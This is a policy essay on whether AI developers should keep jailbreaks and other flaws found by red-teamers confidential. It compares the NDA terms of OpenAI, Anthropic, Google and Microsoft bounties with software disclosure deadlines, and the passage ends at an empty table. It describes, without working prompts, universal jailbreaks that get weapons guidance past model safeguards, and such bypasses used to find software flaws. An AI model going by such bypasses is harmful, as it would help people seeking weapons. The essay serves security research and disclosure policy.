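# Confidentiality of vulnerabilities found by AI red-teamers

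## Who red-teams AI systems and how security flaws are usually disclosed

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or produce harmful output. Companies that build large AI models do this before they release a model and often afterwards. Some testers are employees and others are outsiders, and many sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon may therefore be allowed to tell only the developer.

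Anyone could copy a published attack method, but keeping the flaw confidential means that users, regulators and other developers with the same weakness may never hear about it. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have debated this tradeoff for decades and have developed disclosure practices that AI developers have only partly adopted.

### From instructions to a written finding

The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in wargames, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Cybersecurity then borrowed the term for people who break into their own side's systems. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that, in generative AI, it has come to include provoking a model into hateful, pornographic or wrong answers. The term has no agreed definition. A 2023 US executive order,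 since rescinded, defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's help. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, call that definition strikingly vague because it leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them and how to report them.

One harmless example of red-teaming comes from a pilot run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. In one of its three scenarios, TV Spoilers, developers had to build a chatbot that knew a television series well but did not give away later episodes, as the trade outlet MeriTalk described it. The red-teamers had to get the chatbot to reveal spoilers. NIST instructed them, in *ARIA Orientation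 Slides Red Teamers*, to go after key plot points, major events and the ending of the season, and to try each scenario several times. Other participants, the assessors, then annotated the chatbots' responses.

Commercial tests are organized in much the same way. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that a tester's instructions may describe the model and its existing safeguards, how to use the interface, which risks to focus on and how to document the results. Testers usually record each finding in a set format: the prompt and the model's output, the category of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how they chose that level. A TV Spoilers finding might include the tester's question, the reply that revealed who dies in the finale, the label "spoiler", a rating of "medium", and a note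 that the tester had asked only about episode two.

The developer wants the exact prompt to reproduce the failure, and may turn it into an automated test for later models. Most of the argument about confidentiality concerns the record of that prompt and the model's reply. Nobody minds who else sees the record if the reply is about a television plot, but if it contains instructions for a chemical weapon, a stranger could copy the record and use it.

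### Who does the testing

The developer's own employees can start red-teaming early and work where intellectual property or legal worries keep outsiders away. They have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be in a position to refuse a red-teaming task, and may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching company norms or an NDA.

Invited experts supply knowledge that a company's staff lack, for instance in medicine or regional politics. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Companies often compensate these experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model.

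Contractors work for outside firms, which may be specialist security companies or suppliers of data labour, often overseas. Crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks, have even looser ties to the developer. For an early model, Anthropic recruited several hundred crowd workers without special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Feffer and colleagues report that Anthropic later published the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to use, but they found no standard practice for sharing such results. Volunteers also do some red-teaming. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to get harmful content out of the largest language models.

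A bug bounty is an open invitation to report flaws for payment. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for flaws that let their models produce output that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), researchers have to apply, be accepted by the company and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

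Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test AI systems and report their own conclusions. One is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements. It describes these arrangements in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Another is FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but, even given its standing, dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to act on them.

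Some red-teamers are outsiders who have no contract with the developer, and so no NDA to break. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. But probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and it is unclear whether outsiders are covered by any safe harbour (a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans).

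### Vulnerabilities, behavioural flaws and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that someone could exploit to cause harm. A behavioural flaw is an undesirable pattern in what a model says or does that occurs without an attacker, such as bias or bad advice. OpenAI's testers have found both. In one version of the image generator DALL-E, they found a vulnerability that let certain inputs get sexual images past its defences, which OpenAI strengthened before release. In GPT-4o's speech features, they found a behavioural flaw: the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues count both as results of red-teaming.

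This difference matters greatly for secrecy. Disclosing the voice problem would have warned users while giving criminals little they could use, but publishing the DALL-E inputs before the fix would have given anyone a working method.

Most disputes about confidentiality concern jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions.

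Flaws like these are harder to define than software bugs. When a program crashes or lets in someone without a password, its maker and its critics can usually agree that something is wrong, and an engineer can often point to the faulty code. No specification lists the right answer to every message a person might send to a chatbot, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies rarely discuss how they make that judgement. Severity is also hard to agree on. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a finding in one developer's top severity class might barely interest another. A model may also answer the same message differently on different tries, so reproducibility is a matter of degree.

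Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, though people disagree about how much harder. A programmer can rewrite the faulty line of code and run the attack again to check the fix. A model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so developers retrain the model or put filters around it, and hope this stops similar attacks too. Google holds that jailbreaks do not belong in disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

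Both sides seem to be partly right. A developer who learns of a particular jailbreak can usually close it, but testers keep finding new ones. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Research by one of the two critics of Google's position found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and in August 2026 the two critics cited a recent one in GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship.

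### Three traditions in software security

Someone who finds a security flaw in ordinary software can tell only the vendor, publish the flaw immediately, or tell the vendor first and the public later.

The argument for reporting flaws only to the vendor is that no one else can repair the product and that publicity before the repair mainly helps attackers. It depends on the vendor acting without outside pressure and on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

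Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability at once, without waiting for a fix. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy leaves only users uninformed. Users who know about it can switch the product off or work around the problem, and an embarrassed vendor may fix it sooner. But some flaws are unknown to attackers until someone announces them, which weakens the argument.

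Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the developer first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline. The private period is called an embargo. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and whom else to tell, which the people involved keep asking until no further action is needed and no one else needs to know.

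CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues against immediate publication because announcing a vulnerability that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety, and because 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation. It also argues, from experience, against silence until a fix exists, since finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to go public anyway to pressure the vendor into acting. On this view, a vendor that insists on permanent secrecy may have less control over the timing than one that accepts a deadline.

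### The deadlines, and one bug from report to publication

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It announced this rule in a mailing-list message in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and the rule still stands. CERT/CC can publish sooner if the flaw is being actively exploited, or later if fixing it requires changing an established standard. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, when a researcher asks for help, CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case before contacting the vendor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had sponsored the online platform for this work, took it over in September 2026, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

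Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, changed its disclosure terms on 13 November 2026. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force since 2021, a vendor had 90 days to issue a patch, and if it met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced the team's new rule in *Policy and Disclosure*. The details now become public 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been patched. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A few exceptions remain, such as for flaws that attackers are already using.

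A Windows bug from the summer of 2026 shows how the older rule worked. Project Zero reported it to Microsoft on 23 July (day 0). Within about a week, the team would have published a brief notice naming the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, a practice that Willis (2025) introduced as a trial. The notice tells the public that a flaw exists but contains nothing an attacker could use directly. Microsoft issued its fix on 11 August (day 19), and the first users had protection the same day, according to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. The rule then gave users an extra 30 days to install the update before allowing Project Zero to publish the full details on 10 September (day 49). If Microsoft had not produced a patch, the details would have been due on 21 October (day 90).

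The same bug would have become public on quite different dates under the other rules:

| Rule | Date for the Windows bug's details |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC: 45 days after the report | 6 September 2026 |
| Project Zero, until 13 November 2026: 30 days after a timely patch | 10 September 2026 |
| Silvanovich, now: 90 days after the report | 21 October 2026 |
| Silvanovich, from February 2027: 60 days | 21 September 2026 |
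| Silvanovich, from January 2028: 30 days | 22 August 2026 |

For a bug that the vendor fixes quickly, the current rule leads to slower disclosure than the one it replaced, though its later steps are stricter. Deadlines also don't guarantee a fix. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero still listed six bugs that had passed their 90-day deadline without one, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

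The periods are getting shorter because AI models make flaws harder to keep secret. The models help attackers find flaws, so a second person is more likely to discover the same one during the embargo, and they help attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich concludes that the 30 days after a patch had come to give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because it no longer expects a vulnerability to stay private for months. Project Zero and Anthropic both still use embargoes. Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, so the team lowered the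 limit in stages.

### Does the practice fit AI models?

All these rules assume a flaw that a vendor can fix on a particular day. Once Microsoft had released its update, a Windows user could install it and be safe from that bug, so publication a month later did that user little harm. A jailbreak may never be fixed so definitively, because the developer can block one version and miss a similar one, and the same method may work on a competitor's model whose developer hasn't been told about it.

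Opinion is divided on how far the disclosure practices of software security fit flaws in AI models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, which discussed the question together in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, think bounty programmes could help with AI safeguards much as disclosure helps with ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC, with a limited embargo, while Google doubts that jailbreaks suit disclosure programmes at all. A permanent NDA is hard to justify on security grounds if a jailbreak can be fixed about as reliably as a Windows bug. If it can't, disclosure after a fixed deadline may give attackers a method that still works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of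 AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors it examined offered no channel for reporting a flaw.

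## What the confidentiality terms say

Testers sign NDAs to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological-weapons jailbreaks, and neither company has announced an end date for those NDAs. Google and Microsoft let people publish the flaws they reported after the company has had time to fix them, but both companies pay mostly for conventional security flaws in AI products and generally not for jailbreaks. How long a finding stays secret therefore seems to depend at least as much on the kind of flaw as on the company.

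### OpenAI's network of outside experts

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing group that would test new models. In the announcement, it warned applicants that red-teaming projects often come with an NDA or stay confidential "for an indefinite period". But the FAQ in the same announcement requires an NDA for all work for the network.

Members could still publish their own research, take other jobs, and discuss general methods and findings with each other. OpenAI said it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards (a developer's public reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests). For example, its staff wrote up the DALL-E and voice-imitation flaws described earlier.

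OpenAI decides which of the network's findings become public, when, and in how much detail. If a member thought a system card played down a serious problem, the NDA would presumably stop them from publishing the transcript as evidence.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI described its NDAs more precisely when it began offering bounties for biology jailbreaks. It announced the first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), on 17 July 2025 for its ChatGPT agent model. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. Accepted applicants and their collaborators had to sign an NDA covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

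Prompts and completions (the model's answers) are the parts a stranger could misuse. "Findings" is broader and, on an ordinary reading, includes the bare statement that the safeguards failed or held, which would help an attacker very little. "Communications" would include emails in which a tester and the company argue about how serious a flaw is or whether it qualifies for the prize. Such arguments are common, as FAR.AI's experience shows, and a tester under these terms could not show the emails to anyone else.

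OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (September 2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) use the same sentence. But the task in the GPT-5.5 bounty had five questions instead of ten, and testers could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI application.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It dropped the earlier sentence about prompts, completions, findings and communications, and now tells applicants that they will sign an NDA but not what the NDA covers.

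The scope is probably the same as before. OpenAI presented the programme as a continuation of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and earlier applicants did not need to reapply. If the company had relaxed its terms, it would have had good reason to mention this in an invitation meant to attract researchers. But the omission is weak evidence, and OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether current testers may reveal anything that earlier testers could not.

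Making the programme permanent also removed a natural moment for publication, because a programme that moves from one model to the next has no set end. Testing for the GPT-5.5 bounty ended on 27 July 2026, and OpenAI could have released testers from some of their obligations after that date, although it announced no plan to do so.

### What Anthropic's testers may reveal

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed information about biological threats past its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters meant to block such answers. As of spring 2026, the terms allowed participants to reveal that the programme existed and that they were in it. They needed Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the filters and other safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants,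 or any other information related to the programme.

The ban on disclosing jailbreaks applies even after Anthropic has fixed them. If a tester reports a universal jailbreak and the company blocks it a month later, she may still say only that she took part, even five years on. She needs consent to publish the method and, on a plain reading, even to say that she found one. Another developer whose model has the same weakness would have to hear about it from Anthropic.

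One of the programme's stated aims is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic lists no exception for these either, so a strict reading would forbid participants from discussing a method already circulating online. Anthropic seems unlikely to enforce the rule in such a case, but participants would be relying on its judgement.

Anthropic keeps much wider rights for itself. It may use, store, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. It also allows much less time before disclosing flaws in other vendors' software, and will soon wait only 30 or 45 days. Jailbreaks are harder to fix for good than software bugs, which is a reason for a longer embargo but doesn't obviously justify a permanent one.

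Researchers can avoid these terms by staying out of the programme. Anyone can send Anthropic a universal jailbreak for biological threats through the form at *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, where the company asks for no NDA. Outside researchers would give up the reward, the free access to a test model and the list of questions. They might also have less protection, since they may be breaking the usage policy, whereas participants have permission to attack the model.

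### Google and Microsoft

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google employees Brown and Jaycox (2024) told bug hunters who had asked about disclosure for AI products that the usual rules applied. They summed up Google's position as "We buy bugs, not silence." To qualify for a reward, a finder must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw. Beyond that, Google does not try to control which flaws people disclose or how. Its staff often comment on drafts that finders choose to show them.

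The penalty for publishing too soon is mild. Under Google's general bounty rules in early 2025, a finder who disclosed a flaw before it was fixed would usually lose the reward, though Google judged each case separately. The same applied to anyone who reported a flaw through a broker, because Google objected to finders sharing flaws with third parties for any purpose except getting them fixed.

These generous terms did not cover jailbreaks, which Google had left out of its bounty. Brown and Jaycox explained that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google also pays whoever reports a flaw first, which requires deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same, and that is difficult. Any given model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case Google could never fix them all. The company planned to give selected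 researchers grants to study jailbreaks, but Brown and Jaycox did not explain what those researchers could publish.

By the time Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025, it had paid bug hunters more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still holds that jailbreaks do not belong in such programmes. Its policy is therefore good evidence that a large AI developer can accept publication of ordinary flaws, but we can infer little from it about how such a developer would treat a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model.

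Microsoft's rules are stricter and more precise than Google's. Submitting a flaw to Microsoft means accepting its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026. The finder may not disclose the flaw to third parties until Microsoft has fixed it, even by sending a paper about it to a journal or conference for review. After the fix, the finder may describe the work in general terms and show demonstrations that others cannot reverse-engineer, but must wait another 30 days before releasing code or details that would make attacks easier. A finder who breaks these rules may have to repay the bounty and may lose the right to take part again.

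Microsoft fixed the Windows bug from the summer of 2026 on 11 August, so a bounty hunter could have published the full details on 10 September, the same day Project Zero's old rule allowed publication. If Microsoft had failed to produce a patch, Project Zero would have published on 21 October, but a bounty hunter would have had to keep waiting because Microsoft's confidentiality clause has no end date for unpatched bugs.

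Microsoft withdraws the bounty from anyone who sets a deadline for the fix, as Project Zero and CERT/CC routinely do. It also forbids finders to threaten publication to get a larger reward, although disclosure that follows its coordinated process does not count as a threat. Someone who disagrees with Microsoft about how serious a flaw is can ask for one further review within 30 days, and the company's answer is final. OpenAI's security page requires people who send the company encrypted incident reports to share the information "unconditionally", which appears to rule out deadlines too.

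Like Anthropic, Microsoft reserves the right to publish. The finder keeps ownership of the report but gives Microsoft a permanent licence to reproduce it, display it in public and use it in marketing.

Microsoft's bounty doesn't cover most jailbreaks either. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the company's AI assistant and pays $100 to $30,000 for technical flaws, such as one that exposes other people's data. Reports of harmful or offensive output typically earn nothing, though people can submit them through the same portal. Microsoft asks people who find flaws in OpenAI's model to report them directly to OpenAI. Someone who gets dangerous biological information out of Copilot may therefore have found a flaw that Microsoft won't pay for, and the bounty that would pay for a similar flaw comes with OpenAI's NDA.

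### Contractors and crowd workers

People who red-team for a wage have obligations set by an employer or a contracting firm, so bounty terms reveal little about them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on red-teamers' mental health, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) report that NDAs typically cover the exploits and vulnerabilities these workers find. The paper does not quote a contract, so it does not show how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, what exceptions there are, or whether a worker owes it to the contracting firm, the developer or both.

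Such workers may keep quiet about more than their NDAs cover. Many depend on a series of short projects, and Pendse and colleagues point out that speaking openly about how the job affects them can be economically dangerous. They also think NDAs may leave workers free to talk about their feelings, but that would depend on the wording. OpenAI's list of prompts, completions, findings and communications does not obviously include a tester's feelings about the work. Anthropic's ban on disclosing "any other information related to the Program" might seem to include them, at least to a tester who cannot afford a lawyer.

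A developer can always decide to release this kind of material, as Anthropic did with its early crowd workers' attacks.

### The terms side by side

| Programme | Who is bound | What the duty covers | How long it lasts | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Experts working on a project | Work done for the network | Possibly indefinitely | OpenAI; members may publish separate research of their own |
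| OpenAI, biology bounties, July 2025 to April 2026 | Accepted testers | All prompts, completions, findings and communications | No end date announced | No right for testers announced |
| OpenAI, biology bounty since July 2026 | Accepted testers | An NDA of unannounced scope | No end date announced | No right for testers announced |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty, spring 2026 | All participants | Everything except the programme's existence and one's own part in it | No end date, even after a fix | Anthropic; participants with its consent |
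| Google, bounties, 2024 to early 2025 | Finders who want a reward | The reported flaw; jailbreaks out of scope | Reasonable notice and time for a fix | The finder |
| Microsoft, bounties, November 2026 | Anyone who submits a flaw | The submission | Until the fix, plus 30 days for exploit details | The finder after those dates; Microsoft under its licence |
| Contract work, as Pendse and colleagues describe it | Red-teamers, typically | Exploits and vulnerabilities | Not reported | Not reported |

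It also matters when the duty begins. OpenAI's and Anthropic's testers sign before they start work, so they do not yet know what they will find. A tester who later discovers something she thinks the public ought to know cannot escape the duty by turning down the reward. A Google bug hunter can examine the flaw before deciding whether the reward is worth delaying disclosure. Microsoft's terms fall between these. They apply to anyone who takes part, but the penalties for early disclosure are loss of the bounty and exclusion from the programme.

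OpenAI and Anthropic give their testers something in exchange for signing early. Anthropic's participants get the questions that a jailbreak has to answer, which are themselves sensitive. Google's bug hunters mostly attack publicly available products, so they have less confidential material to protect.

### Where the "security reasons" come from

Pendse and colleagues also give a reason for the secrecy. After noting that content moderators seldom get public credit, they say red-teamers are in a similar position, encouraged "or even required" to keep vulnerabilities inside their organisation "for security reasons". They cite one source for the encouragement and another for the requirement, but neither gives much support to the claim that security is the reason.

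In a 2018 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Joseph DeMarco discusses how to limit the legal and reputational risks of exercises in which a company has people break into its own systems. The article came out four years before the release of ChatGPT. DeMarco advises marking the documents from such an exercise as legally privileged. Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, so an opponent in a lawsuit normally cannot demand to see them.

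This protection could help a company if criminals later got in through a weakness that the exercise had exposed, because customers who sued would want to prove that the company had known about it for months. But this purpose is separate from keeping an attack method away from criminals, and a company might want to keep a report out of court even when the flaw was no longer dangerous. DeMarco's advice also concerns conventional break-ins, so it is not evidence of what AI developers ask of the people who test their models.

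Pendse and colleagues cite a January 2024 *Boston Globe* article by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong as their source for the confidentiality requirement. Selinger and Leong had red-teamed AI systems themselves and wrote mainly about the emotional toll. They describe their NDAs as protecting trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because competitors do not have them. Their article is direct evidence that some AI red-teamers must keep information confidential, but two people's experience cannot show how common such agreements are.

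The claim that red-teamers must keep their findings confidential is still right for many of them, and the companies' own terms support it better than either citation does. "Encouraged" is also a fair description of Google's bounty, where a finder who publishes early risks losing only the reward. "Inside their organisation" fits less well, because bounty hunters and invited experts owe confidentiality to companies they don't work for.

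The reasons for confidentiality are harder to establish from the terms. Microsoft does give a security reason, that protecting customers is its highest priority, and Google asks for time to fix the flaw. Anthropic writes that its NDA is there "to protect Program confidentiality", which only restates the rule. OpenAI gives no reason for the NDA in its bounty announcements, although both it and Anthropic are plainly worried about biological weapons. That worry explains why they would keep the prompts and the model's answers secret, but it is a much weaker explanation for barring a tester from showing anyone an email about whether she won the prize.

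## The case for keeping findings inside the organisation

In OpenAI's 2024 white paper on external testers, Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can create information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. For example, exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse of the model. They want developers to respond with "control of information, stringent access protocols, and responsible disclosure practices". In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) gives the same reason for limiting the release of red-teaming data: adversaries could use a published flaw as a blueprint.

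Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure, which normally ends in publication. Ahmad and colleagues therefore make a case for controlling when and how a finding is published. OpenAI's NDAs, which have no announced end date, are stricter than that case requires. But even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want the NDAs narrowed, hold that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

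### Why a published jailbreak is dangerous

Finding a jailbreak can take months of specialist work, but using one may only require copying and pasting. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication usually helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Top experts could have found it themselves, and beginners can't use it. Ready-made exploit code is an exception because it takes so little skill to use that publishing it also helps "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's attacks. A jailbreak that works on the first try is at least as easy to use as that code.

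Some dangerous people are already interested in jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

In 2026 Anthropic made secrecy part of a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak posted on social media gets the highest score for ease of obtaining, while one that a trusted tester has reported only to Anthropic gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed.

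Anthropic gives a jailbreak its lowest severity rating if it gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The security reason for secrecy can therefore lapse without a fix, once the forbidden information is easy to get elsewhere.

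Biological weapons are the opposite case. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models against known jailbreaks for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. When deciding what to publish, the researchers judged their material by the worst harm it could realistically cause and treated every decision to publish as irreversible. They closely scrutinised material on weapons of mass destruction because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because the main thing attackers lack is specialised knowledge. If attackers mainly lacked materials instead, a leaked chatbot answer would help them much less.

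The best argument for staying silent at first is probably that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer that has kept a jailbreak secret for too long can still publish it. A tester might reply that someone else will soon post the same jailbreak anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### When a fix ends the danger

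Fixing a jailbreak makes the prompt much less dangerous, but if a tester used it to get accurate instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions stay accurate. Hardly anyone needs them for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons: the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. There may therefore always be a case for keeping such answers secret.

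The case for keeping an attack prompt secret depends on how good the fix is. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure often works for software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users get it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the system.

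Shevlane and Dafoe expect flaws that involve AI to be harder to patch than software, but mostly because AI systems can exploit social habits, which isn't how jailbreaks work. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no one can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model or its filters, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change both for every user at once. A fix for a jailbreak can therefore spread quickly, much as a fix for a website does, although a complete fix is hard to achieve, as it is with locks.

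Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a developer can largely block a known jailbreak but may not be able to prevent all of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards of the Claude Fable 5 model and used it to identify several software flaws. Less than three weeks after the US government intervened, Anthropic had a new filter ready that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it aims to find the major ones before malicious actors do.

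This is good evidence for an embargo of some weeks, but rather weak evidence for a permanent one. Most jailbreaks will get less attention than one that alarmed a government, so their fixes may take longer, but Anthropic finished this fix well within the 90 days that Project Zero allows for ordinary software.

Some jailbreaks justify longer secrecy. Anthropic's draft scale allows the company to raise the severity of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to block. Maple and colleagues point out that no one can centrally patch open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models gives a reason to delay publication until all of them have acted, though it hardly justifies withholding the finding from the other companies.

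### Commercial and legal reasons

Testers often see a model months before the public does. If they could talk freely, competitors would learn what the model can do and perhaps when it will be released. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an intellectual property hazard and lists NDAs among the usual protections. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also treats trade secrets as a legitimate reason, separate from the danger of misuse, to restrict access to research material.

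Much of this reason disappears on release day, when competitors can try the model themselves. After that, confidentiality mainly protects the design of the filters and the training methods, which may stay valuable for years. Ahmad and colleagues add that results from early versions can become obsolete as the developer adds safeguards. A tester who described an early version's failures on release day might mislead the public about the finished product, unless she said which version she tested.

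Ahmad and colleagues also worry about "picking early winners". Red-teamers often have research or business interests, and early access may give them an unfair advantage over people the developer did not invite. An NDA stops a tester from publishing the first paper on an unreleased model, but she could still use what she has learned to start designing a product around the model's new abilities without telling anyone. Confidentiality is therefore only a partial remedy, and there is little need for it once everyone else has had time to study the model.

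Test questions have to stay secret for a different reason. A developer who knows them can train the model to handle them without making it safer in general. Maple and colleagues withheld their prompts partly to prevent this, and they think developers should learn in general terms how a model failed but not see the test items. Here the evaluator keeps information from the developer so that an inflated score doesn't mislead the public, and this reason applies for as long as the test is in use.

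Confidentiality may also help employees write more honest internal reports. An employee who expects a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read her report may leave out the most alarming findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting risks at all, since the record might help plaintiffs prove negligence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that, without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

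People may argue more frankly about how serious a flaw is if they know the discussion will stay private. This can explain the ban on sharing emails about severity, while the fear of biological weapons can't. But the workshop participants proposed safe harbours for people who report risks, which would encourage candour by reducing the penalty for disclosure. A company could also keep its employees' opinions private and still publish the facts they were arguing about.

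Legal privilege, which DeMarco recommends for reports on conventional break-in exercises, works similarly. It usually lasts as long as the client wants, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts, so describing a flaw to a lawyer doesn't make the flaw itself privileged.

Companies are least likely to cite reputation as a reason for confidentiality, but the stakes can be high. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models, its newest, for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic investigated and found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and it regarded the jailbreak that led to the suspension as minor.

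A developer could fairly conclude from this that outsiders judge findings poorly without context, especially while the industry has no agreed measure of severity. That is a reason to publish the context too, but it doesn't justify hiding serious flaws, for which the company would deserve the damage to its reputation.

The table gives each reason its most generous reading.

| Reason | Exact prompt and answer | Type of flaw | Existence of the flaw | Tester's experience | When the reason lapses |
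|---|---|---|---|---|---|
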